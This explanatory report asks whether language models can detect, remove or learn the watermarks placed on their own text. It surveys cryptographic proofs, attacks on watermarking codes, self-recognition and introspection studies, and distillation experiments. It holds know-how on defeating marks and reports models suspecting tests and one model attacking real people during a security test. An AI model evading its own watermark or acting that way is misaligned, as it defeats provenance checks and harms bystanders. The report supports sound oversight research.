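Christ and Gunn's proof that the rules stay hidden needs more than one-way functions. It also relies on the difficulty of learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of working out a secret string of bits from many random parity sums when some of the answers are wrong. Without the errors this is simple algebra, but with them it appears to be very hard. The proof holds if LPN resists even attackers whose running time grows as fast as 2^√n, where n is the size of the problem. It also holds if LPN and a second problem, planted XOR, both resist every polynomial-time attacker. Planted XOR is the problem of finding a small set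 of strings that cancel each other out, hidden in a large random collection.

Special assumptions of this kind may be unavoidable. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, explain that anyone who can build a robust undetectable watermark can also build a pseudorandom code. Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, show that standard cryptographic tools such as public-key encryption are not enough to build such a code, at least when they are used as black boxes. A mark that has to survive editing therefore depends on narrower and less thoroughly tested mathematics than one that doesn't.

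### Whether a more capable observer could do better

An "efficient" observer is one with limited computing power, however intelligent it is. A superintelligent observer on real hardware is still efficient in this sense, so if the proof applies, intelligence alone does not help. Whether the proof applies depends on how much computing power the observer has, whether the mathematical assumption holds, whether the key stays secret and how well the watermark is implemented.

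An observer with unlimited computing power could easily tell the boxes apart. Christ, Gunn and Zamir show that if the key has K bits and every response carries a mark, about 20K responses, half from each box, contain enough information to do so. For a 128-bit key that is 2,560 responses, fewer than some of the experiments in the last section used. But the method tries every possible key. Without a shortcut, that is infeasible for any real observer, including a model that could read all its own published text.

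Finding a shortcut would take a mathematical discovery, which a more capable observer might well be better at making. Results on images illustrate the difference between noticing patterns and doing cryptanalysis. The designers of an image watermark based on Christ and Gunn's codes trained a neural network to recognise marked images, and it failed. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the structure of the code instead. With rules covering three positions, its two detection methods recognised 93% and 96% of marked images from the now-outdated Stable Diffusion 2.1, with no false alarms. Both methods start from the public key, the half of a key pair that embeds marks. A developer that does all its own watermarking need not publish it.

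Keeping that half secret does not solve the problem if the rules are too short. Christ, Golowich and colleagues point out that the most robust version of the image watermark uses rules covering three positions, so an attacker can recover them from marked images by exhaustive search. They add that every pseudorandom code before theirs was open to an attack whose number of steps grows as n^(log n), much more slowly than cryptographers would like. With n = 16,384 this is still about 2¹⁹⁶ steps, so the attack is no practical threat to codes with long rules. Schemes described as "undetectable" can therefore have very different margins of safety.

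The key also has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can run the detector and check whether a text is marked. A public detector lets anyone check a text too, even if the key stays on the developer's servers. The game gives the observer no such detector, so even a perfectly undetectable scheme would not stop a user, or a model with web access, from confirming a mark this way. Learning the rules from the detector's answers is a separate matter. Alrabiah and colleagues show what a code needs to withstand removal by an attacker who can query the detector.

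Implementation mistakes can make a mark detectable even when the proof behind it is sound. Wang and colleagues found that the published procedure for generating keys often produced weak ones, in which certain positions of the seed were always equal before the software added noise. For text, with rules covering three or four positions and the longest seeds they considered, nearly every key was weak. They propose a corrected procedure that makes weak keys very rare but takes longer to run. At some settings, an ordinary computer can detect the mark in under a second, because detection takes only about 2²² (four million) operations.

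### Undetectability does not prevent removal

An observer who can't detect a mark may still be able to remove it. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether one response is as good as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, over many repetitions, can lead to a wide range of other good responses. The attacker can then find an unmarked response of equal quality without having the key or knowing which scheme the developer uses, so the result also applies to undetectable schemes.

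*Watermarks in the Sand* reports removing the marks of three schemes, none of them undetectable, from text by Llama 2 7B. The average score on a green-list mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original text by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. These models are long outdated, but the paper argues that both assumptions become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a better model is also a better judge of quality.

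The theorem guarantees less than removal in the sense used so far, because the new response has to match the old one in quality but not in content. That would be enough for a student who wants an essay that earns the same grade, but it might not be for someone who needs to pass on particular facts. The small changes also have to come from a source that does not add the mark again, so a watermarked model cannot remove the mark by rewriting its own text. In the experiments, a weaker unmarked model made the changes.

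Christ, Gunn and Zamir had already proved that a mark's undetectability can be used to remove it. If no observer can tell that the model's choice of a single next token is marked, text assembled from separate single-token responses can't carry a mark either. The attacker must be able to specify how a response begins, and needs one query per token. At GPT-4's prices in 2023, generating an 8,000-token text this way would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48.

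Cryptographers accept these limits and prove robustness only against restricted changes, such as a bounded number of edits, because a capable enough attacker can always write an unmarked response without using the marked one.

### The dispute over what "secure" means

Gesny and Giboulot object that designers have confused cryptographic security with watermark security. They take the distinction from a 2006 paper by Ingemar Cox, Gwenaël Doërr and Teddy Furon, who argued that an attacker can break a watermarking system without fully uncovering its secret. Their example is the forging scenario described earlier. If the scheme is based on a pseudorandom code, an attacker needs only one image to copy another user's mark and get that innocent user blamed, without breaking the encryption.

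The cryptographers appear not to have replied directly, but they had never presented undetectability as protection against forging. Christ and Gunn value it mainly because it guarantees quality. If no efficient test can distinguish marked output from unmarked output, then marking has not reduced any kind of quality that can be measured efficiently. They call undetectability essential for steganography but say that its necessity for watermarks is "less clear".

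Some cryptographers had also noticed the gap before Gesny and Giboulot. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out that the usual guarantee against false alarms covers only people who have never seen marked text. They propose a stronger guarantee, under which even an attacker who has seen many marked responses and can use the detector should be unable to produce a text that passes as marked unless it closely resembles one of those responses.

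Ordinary digital signatures would prevent forging, but changing a single character invalidates them, so earlier schemes that relied on them were not robust to edits. Lin and colleagues designed signatures that remain valid for texts close to the signed one and are infeasible to forge for texts far from it. Their scheme, from February 2026, is the first to be undetectable, robust and unforgeable at once. It can also recover the original passage that someone copied from. But its guarantee covers only substituted words, not inserted or deleted ones. It is also designed for text, whereas Gesny and Giboulot's objection concerns images.

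The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The cryptographers' definition is the relevant one for whether a model could suspect, confirm or learn its own mark from its outputs. But Gesny and Giboulot are right that undetectability is not enough to stop someone from using a mark to frame an innocent party.

### From proofs to working systems

Wang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first real test of Christ and Gunn's scheme on text. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that is now dated, and responses of 1,024 tokens. At normal settings the developer's own detector could not find the mark, because the text had too little entropy. They then raised the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. At 1.4 the detector recognised 60% of the texts, but these often switched from one language to another. Detection improved at 1.6 and 1.8, by which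 point the text was almost unreadable.

They could test their attacks only on this unreadable text. One method recognised 61% of marked texts when the rules covered three positions and 98% when they covered four, with no false alarms. Longer rules should make the mark harder to find, but at these lengths they gave no practical protection. Wang and colleagues also calculated that an attack aimed at removal never takes more than about 2⁷⁵ operations with seeds of up to 2¹⁷ bits. Reaching the usual standard of 2¹²⁸ operations would require a seed of more than 2²⁴ bits, but even a response of 32,768 tokens provides only about 2²⁰.

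The difficulty seems to come from combining stealth with resistance to editing, since stealth alone need not require much text. Li and colleagues calculate that a statistically distortion-free mark can identify one of N users from about log N / h tokens, where h is the entropy per token. For a million users and one bit per token, this is about 20 tokens, plus another 20 to keep the chance of accusing any particular innocent user below about one in a trillion. But their decoder requires the model's probabilities and the text exactly as the model wrote it. They leave open the case of edited text.

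In December 2025, Christ, Golowich and colleagues published a code that avoids short rules altogether. They take a standard error-correcting code, secretly shuffle the positions, secretly relabel the symbols at each position and add random errors. The security rests on a new conjecture that the result looks random to any efficient observer. Leaving out any of the three kinds of scrambling makes some codes recognisable. The conjecture follows from an earlier one that cryptographers had used for private database searches, but both are fairly new, and Christ, Golowich and colleagues invite others to try to break theirs.

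If the conjecture holds, the watermark has no known attack of the n^(log n) kind and survives insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It works at a realistic, constant amount of entropy per token. It would also resist a bounded number of edits by an attacker who had the key, so a developer could publish the detector without making removal easier, though the mark would then no longer be hidden. However, the mark is guaranteed to survive edits to only a small share of the text. That share falls roughly with the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides it by about 128.

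Wang and Shang published two constructions in the same month. One is efficient, and they tested it on models with three and seven billion parameters. The other is undetectable if a variant of the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is hard, but they present it as a theoretical design. SynthID-Text was also built for everyday use, and it has no proof of undetectability across many responses under one key.

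## What can a model tell about its own outputs and situation?

There is no proof that the watermarks on Gemini and Claude stay hidden, so whether an observer can infer them depends on what information the observer has. In the published experiments, the observers were people with a budget and a program for sending prompts. A model examining its own output would know some things that these people had to estimate, but it would lack most of what made their experiments work.

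### The model and the outside analyst

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) describes the marking of a token with a short formula:

P_W = F(P_M, k)

Here P_M is the model's own distribution for the next token, k is the key, and F is the rule the software uses to adjust P_M. The software then draws the token from the adjusted distribution, P_W. The network computes P_M at every step but never receives k or P_W, only the token that the software drew.

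| Information | Outside analyst | Model in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked probabilities | Estimates from samples, or another model's output | Computed at every step |
| How the method works | Published papers | Whatever the training data contained |
| Outputs under one key | Thousands, from separate conversations | Those in the current conversation |
| Choice of prompts | Free | Up to the users |
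| Records | Complete | Usually none after the conversation ends |
| Detector | None in the experiments described earlier | None, unless there is a public one and the model has web access |

Knowing P_M exactly removes the need for extra samples and the risk of a wrong reference, but it does not make the marked tokens more informative. In the example of "grey" and "overcast", the observer needed about 67 occasions with the same preceding words, even though the calculation assumed that the unmarked probability was known.

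One conversation seldom contains so much repetition. With SynthID-Text as Dathathri and colleagues tested it, a single response contains no useful repetition at all, because the software skips the mark after a repeated run of words. Even an observer who knows P_M to the last decimal place therefore learns nothing from one response. Evidence starts to build up only with the second response under the same key. (A green-list mark does leave some evidence in a single response.)

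The model can also lose its advantage if the developer builds the watermark into the network. *OpenStamp* (2026) describes such a watermark for open models. The method alters the matrix that turns the network's last internal state into logits, so the output probabilities are already marked.

### What a model may have read

A model may have learned from its training data how its watermark works. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can act on facts that they saw only in training. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answered in German. They then asked it to reply as Pangolin, using a prompt that didn't mention German. The model failed after training on many copies of the same description, but succeeded after training on 300 paraphrases of each description. It also had some success when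 the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, which required connecting two facts from different documents.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and larger models in that study did better than smaller ones, so a current model can very probably use what it has read about watermarks. But it also has to connect those facts to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. If the story mentions a medicine he must take every day, he will not look for it until he realises who he is. Similarly, a model could have learned that Anthropic watermarks Claude's text without connecting this to the sentence it is writing.

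A model's training data may also be out of date, and it does not contain the watermark's key. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends earlier cannot have read the announcement. Claude Sonnet 5's output had no watermark when Desyatirikov first tested it but had one by November, so its training data presumably included nothing about its own watermark.

### Recognising its own text

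If models could reliably recognise their own writing, they might also be sensitive to small changes in it. The evidence for such recognition is mixed. In an early study, *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, including some that require a model to recognise text it wrote. All the models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on certain tasks. Newer models have since replaced them, and later studies have looked more closely at how models recognise their own text.

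In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) had one small model summarise or continue about 4,200 texts and then judge its own versions against human ones. After they removed superficial clues such as length, the model picked out its own text in 66% to 73% of pairs. When it saw one text at a time, it gave "yes, I wrote this" a higher probability for its own text than for the human version in 58% to 83% of cases. Guessing would have given 50% in both tests.

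Part of this success may not require self-knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, could also tell the small model's text from human writing. In the paired test, the small model could hardly tell its own text from other chat models' text when the lengths were equal. However, the version without chat training could not recognise its own text at all, so the ability probably comes from the model's experience with its own answers during that training.

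The model made little use of its own probabilities, the advantage that matters most for a watermark. It assigned higher probabilities to its own text than to human text, which would have been a good clue, but its judgements barely followed those probabilities (the correlation was at most 0.16). When Ackerman and Panickssery asked for its reasons, it gave plausible ones that often did not fit the text.

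*Know Thyself?* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) later compared ten models and reported more negative results. Each model was asked whether it had written a given text. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the ten did worse. When asked to name the author, they did about as well as guessing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that they tended to credit good writing to the GPT and Claude families, whatever its source.

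The models' accuracy also fell as the texts got longer, whereas a watermark detector's accuracy rises. The models therefore do not seem to have been adding up evidence token by token.

Results also vary with the task. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) had GPT-4o, now an old model, try to tell its own answers from students' in programming exercises, reflective writing and short-answer questions. Its success depended on the wording of the question, the length of the answer and the style it had been told to write in. Leinonen and Denny advise caution in relying on a language model alone to identify such answers.

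### Spotting words that someone else put in

Other experiments test whether a model can detect changes to its own text. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman et al., 2025) used six models and 36,000 stories. After one model wrote a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) changed a portion of it, and the original model had to identify the changed portion. The answers were consistently better than chance, but some pairs of models gave much better results than others. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and when they came near the beginning or the end.

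*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case than these stories, because the models did not know that something had changed. Testers sometimes write part of a model's reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. To see whether models notice, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text in favour of one option and asked the model afterwards whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

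When the insertion opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion's position, and raised no false alarms. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, it noticed 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped them notice insertions but caused more false alarms.

In another experiment, they replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to judge how likely it was that a given reply had been replaced. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never remarked on a replaced reply, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

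The models often relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the replies. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answer, and its answers changed when Wang and colleagues removed the tags. Style was also an important clue, since Anthropic's models became much better at spotting inserted reasoning after a different model had reworded it.

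A watermark leaves none of these clues. The software chooses among tokens that the model gave a reasonable probability, so the style and opinions remain the model's own. If the key favours "overcast" over "grey", the model might well have written the same sentence without the watermark.

### Noticing interference inside the network

Some models can occasionally detect changes to their own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey at Anthropic found patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts, such as text in capital letters, and injected them into a model's activity while it was running. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. Control trials had no injection. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the right concept, and some other models did so less often. Lindsey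 cautions that the rest of what the model says about the experience may be invented.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured how often a model fails at a similar task. They injected concepts into the open model Qwen-32B while it processed an earlier part of its context, then asked it about the injections later. By default, the model detected 0.3% of them. With a document in its context arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible 3.17.

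Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw clear signs of the injection inside the network even when the model's answer denied that there had been one. These signs faded in the last layers, before the model produced its answer. A model may therefore still contain the information when its answer reports nothing unusual.

But a watermark in the sampling software does not act on the network's internal activity, so there is no injection to notice. It could leave a trace only in the relation between what the network predicted and the token that was fed back to it.

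Models do keep some record of that relation. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found patterns of activity in Llama 3.1 70B that track how surprising the latest token was. Surprise here means S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model had given the token. It affects how certain the model is about what comes next:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the token arrived and ΔH is the change afterwards. The constant a measures how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more surprising than expected, and β is a general drift, which was strongly negative in chat. Asvin G. and Lindsey made the model less certain about the next token by artificially shifting the internal pattern towards higher surprise.

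This comparison would not reveal a watermark, because a word's surprise depends only on the probability the model gave it, not on the key. If the model gave "overcast" a probability of 0.4 and "grey" 0.6, the surprise is 0.92 nats for "overcast" and 0.51 nats for "grey", whichever word the key favoured. The average surprise is 0.67 nats under ordinary sampling, and also under a distortion-free watermark when averaged over all keys.

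Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that chat models are more certain when they continue their own text. Each of five models had lower entropy on its own responses than on those of the other four. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion. This is a kind of recognition, though the model may not be able to report it.

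In Llama's own chat responses, the median entropy was only 0.02 nats per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.7% for one token. A watermark could therefore change almost nothing at at least half of the positions. A long response from such a model gives both the model and an outside analyst far fewer useful observations than its length suggests.

The model used a different mechanism to judge whether someone had prefilled its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave it open requests, such as naming a food and explaining why it was interesting. While the model was answering, they replaced its stored representation of the request with that of a request for one particular food. In all eight topics they tried, they could make the model say that an answer it had written itself was prefilled. None of the information that changed its judgement was in the surprise signal. The model seems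 to have compared the topic of its answer with the topic it had intended, and a watermark that swaps "grey" for "overcast" doesn't change the topic. The models in these experiments were much less capable than the best models of 2026, and the prompts were simple, so newer models may have other ways of recognising their text.

### Suspecting a test

Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

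The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected it was being tested, not how well it can tell tests from real use. That also depends on how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary conversations. If that rate were 90%, for example, the suspicion would provide only about 0.06 nats of evidence that a given conversation was a test.

Models can be wrong about their own situation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company. None of the four models they tested could reliably tell the simulation from data on real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a more serious mistake. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated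 the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation.

A model that always correctly identified tests would not necessarily be good at finding watermarks. The signs of a test are in the meaning of the prompt, such as an implausible company or an opportunity to misbehave that comes up too conveniently. A single prompt can contain enough of these signs to identify a test, and a model trained on many descriptions of safety tests has learned to recognize them.

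A watermark key is a random number, and the words it makes more likely have no meaning in common. A single use of "overcast" does not show whether the key made that word more likely. The effect appears only in word frequencies over many repetitions under the same key, and better judgement cannot replace that data. A model that readily suspects it is being tested may just as readily suspect that its text is watermarked. In Claude's case the suspicion would be correct, but it would not help Claude identify which words are marked.

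### Has anyone asked a model about its own watermark?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can detect a statistical watermark in its own output. A correct answer would prove little, because a model that had read Anthropic's announcement could answer "yes" without finding anything in the text. To show detection, the model would have to give different answers for marked and unmarked responses that it had written to the same prompts.

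The closest experiment used a different kind of watermark. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) hid a message in placeholder text using ten methods that insert invisible characters or replace ordinary characters and spaces with lookalikes. Six models then judged whether the text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten marked versions and the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one marked version, and the small model Teuken 7B missed nine. Because only one text was unmarked, the experiment provides little evidence about how often the models raise false alarms.

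None of the models could extract the whole hidden message when Hellmeier gave them only the name of the method or of the paper describing it. When they also had the program that hid the message, GPT-5 recovered it for four methods and Gemini 2.5 Pro for five. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered none and often answered with some version of "Hello World".

Newer models have since replaced those and would probably do better. But unusual characters are part of the text a model receives, so it can detect them in a single reading. Hellmeier deliberately excluded watermarks that work through word choice, as Gemini's and Claude's do.

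An informal test of SynthID-Text on single responses used people as its subjects. For *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke asked the open model Qwen3-30B ten questions and published three answers to each, one of them watermarked. In the first round, 278 readers identified an average of 3.92 watermarked answers, compared with the 3.33 expected from guessing. The watermarked answer came first in six of the ten questions, so always choosing the first answer would have scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 new readers averaged 3.4. Some readers who scored 7 or 8 said they had worked out how to spot the watermark, but about 90 of the roughly 4,700 people who eventually took the quiz would have scored 7 or more by guessing.

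## Can a model absorb a watermark through training?

One conversation rarely contains enough watermarked text for a model to find the pattern, but training can expose the model to millions of watermarked passages. In experiments since 2023, models trained on watermarked text have picked up the watermark's word preferences, sometimes strongly enough to trigger the detector with no watermarking software running. The model doesn't need to reason about the watermark or have any information about it for this to happen.

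### What training on marked text rewards

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. For each token, the training software computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training on text from another model is called distillation. The model that produced the text is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student.

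In the earlier example, a fixed key makes "overcast" follow certain words 64% of the time instead of 40%. A student that still predicts 40% has an average loss of 0.77 nats at that spot, while one that predicts 64% has the lowest possible average loss, 0.65 nats. Reproducing the mark therefore lowers the student's loss by 0.12 nats, which is the KL divergence between marked and unmarked text. The same divergence limits how fast an observer can gather evidence of a mark.

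The student model has no access to the key. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that any mark the student inherits must come from the outputs it imitates. If the software used an unrelated pattern for every response, as in the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, the tilts would cancel out across the training set, leaving no pattern for the student to reproduce.

### Which watermarks a student can learn

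Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tested the green-list scheme, Aaronson's scheme and the fixed-sequence scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues. They used Llama 2 7B, now long out of date, as both teacher and student. The teacher generated 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens, and the student trained on them once. The student then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens each with ordinary sampling, and the researchers used the key to check these for the watermark.

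The table gives the median p-value, which is about 0.5 for unmarked text. The last column gives the probability that the detector ranks a passage by the student model above one by a human.

| Scheme | Preceding tokens the key uses | Teacher's p-value | Student's p-value | Student ranked above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list, δ = 2 | 0 (one list for all text) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
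| Green-list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
| Green-list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Aaronson's | 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| Aaronson's | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 0.88 |
| Aaronson's | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Fixed sequence, 256 starting places | None | 10⁻⁴ (the test's minimum) | 10⁻⁴ (the test's minimum) | 0.97 |

The student learned all three schemes in at least some settings, but the result weakened sharply with each extra preceding token the watermark depended on. This is because most longer runs of tokens are too rare to learn from, which is also the problem for outside analysts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token would appear about 3,300 times on average in 164 million tokens of text, but a particular pair would appear only about once in fifteen texts of that size.

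When the schemes used the two preceding tokens, the student learned Aaronson's scheme much better than the green-list scheme, probably for the same reason that outsiders notice it more easily. About a third of the three-token runs in the marked text were also duplicates, which gave the student more practice on the same runs.

Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training from 5 million to 164 million tokens and found that learning improved with more training, with no sign of levelling off. In a variant where the student learned from the teacher's full marked probabilities, five times as much training lowered the p-value for the two-token green list from 0.1 to 0.012. A mark that uses more preceding tokens therefore takes more training to absorb, but absorbing it may still be possible.

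Pythia 1.4B learned the one-token green list about as well as Llama did, even though it is smaller than the teacher, belongs to a different model family and uses a different vocabulary. Further training on ordinary text was enough to remove the learned watermark.

### Traces too faint for the ordinary detector

In these experiments all of the student's training text was marked, but a real training set would mix marked and unmarked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured how small the marked share could be and still be detectable in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). A mark is "radioactive" if training on marked text leaves a trace in the model that the key holder can measure. The term comes from computer vision, where a 2020 study found such traces in image models after marking only 1% of the training data, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026).

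Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a watermark whose green list depended on the two preceding tokens. They mixed these with unmarked pairs in various proportions and trained Llama 1 on the result. The two models had previously learned from different data, so a shared starting point could not explain why Llama 1 picked up the watermark.

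How much marked text the test needed depended on what the key holder knew:

- With the student's weights but not its training texts, a 5% share of marked text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵.
- With both the weights and the training texts, a 1% share gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.
- With the training texts but only the student's replies, a 1% share gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.
- With only the replies and no knowledge of the training texts, the share had to be at least 10% for a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

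The ordinary detector failed on the student's text because the trace was too weak. The researchers instead scored 225,000 tokens when they had the weights and 600,000 when they had only replies, and concentrated on runs of words that had probably appeared in the student's training data. They also had to exclude favoured words that the student might have copied from a marked prompt. Without that precaution, the test on replies gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked text.

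The trace was weaker when the watermark used more preceding tokens, as Gu and colleagues had also found. When all the training text was watermarked and the test scored 30,000 tokens, typical p-values for green-list watermarks were about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. For Aaronson's scheme, they were about 10⁻⁴⁷, 10⁻¹⁸ and 0.002.

Those results are from 2024, on models that are now obsolete, and they did not cover SynthID-Text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested SynthID-Text alongside Aaronson's scheme and a two-key variant of Aaronson's scheme, all with three preceding tokens. A 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote out its reasoning for 5,000 mathematics problems. Filtering left between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions for each scheme, and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on them. All three watermarks left a clear trace in the student. For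 the two-key scheme, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴ with plain scoring and 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the best weighting of tokens.

The 2026 test's two thousand solutions can't be compared directly with Gu and colleagues' 640,000 samples, because the two studies measured different things. Gu and colleagues tested whether a 200-token passage by the student would look marked. The 2026 test fed the student its own training texts, recorded its preferred next token at each position and pooled between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions. All the training texts were marked, and the test required access to them, the key and the weights. Under those conditions, a tiny bias is enough to produce an extreme p-value, even if no single passage by the student would look suspicious.

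The watermark also made little difference to what else the students learned. Their scores on a standard mathematics test rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80% after training on watermarked solutions, and to 75.5% after training on unwatermarked ones.

Some other kinds of mark pass to a student much more strongly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one built into the weights of a model made up of many specialised parts, called experts. The mark favours certain tokens in contexts that activate chosen experts. After a student that had no experts itself was trained on 40,000 passages by the marked teacher, about 20 million tokens, the detector recognised 79% to 81% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. For images, *SERUM* (2026) reports detection rates of 52% to 97% for models trained on marked pictures, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

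### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In the typical experiment, a teacher model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. The student trains on what is left and may then name the cat as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when the student and teacher shared a base model.

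Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network (a method called LoRA) but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's training method is not public, so the limits of the effect are still uncertain.

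We can infer little about watermarks from subliminal learning. A love of cats is a single disposition that the teacher already has, whereas a watermark key sets thousands of unrelated preferences, one for each run of preceding words. A watermark is also present in the training text's choice of tokens, so a student can learn it directly, which is why it passes between model families. Neither study tested a keyed signal, and nothing in them suggests that a student could work out a key from innocent-looking data.

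*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel. Its student models wrote all of their own training text and received only scores from an AI evaluator. The evaluator had a hidden list of preferences, such as for one style of quotation mark or one way of structuring a program. If an answer was good enough, the evaluator raised or lowered its score by 5% of the scale, depending on which alternative it used. With one preference at a time, the students' use of the favoured alternative rose by 6 to 65 percentage points. An audit then flagged all eight marked models it examined and none of 40 others. A hidden pattern can thus enter a model through scores alone, though these patterns were a few consistent habits, much easier to learn than a text watermark's rules.

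### Reproducing, knowing and evading

The studies of watermarked training data all found that student models reproduce a pattern, but there is no evidence in them of a student model recovering the key or evading the detector.

Someone with the key can work out which tokens it favours after any run of words, even one that nobody has ever written. A student model learns these preferences only for the runs it met often enough in training, and it can't infer the rest from them because the key treats each run independently. When Sander and colleagues (2024) trained a student on watermarked English text, a test for the watermark gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on its English output, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² on its output in four other languages. If the student had learned the key, it could have used the pattern equally well in every language.

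To evade the detector, a model has to produce text with a low score, but absorbing a watermark raises the score. Before training, text from Gu and colleagues' student model scored like unmarked text. After training, in the settings the student learned well, nearly all of its text scored as marked. Training on marked text penalises the student for avoiding the tokens the watermark favours, which it would have to do to evade detection.

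The weights of such a student contain something like the approximate table of rules that outside analysts have built from queries. But none of these studies tested whether the student could describe the pattern, notice it in a passage or avoid it. Further training removed the mark in Gu and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers, not the student, chose the new training text. Reproducing a mark is more directly useful for forgery than for evasion. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to produce text that often passed as another model's. With SynthID-Text, it often passed on one dataset but mostly failed on another.

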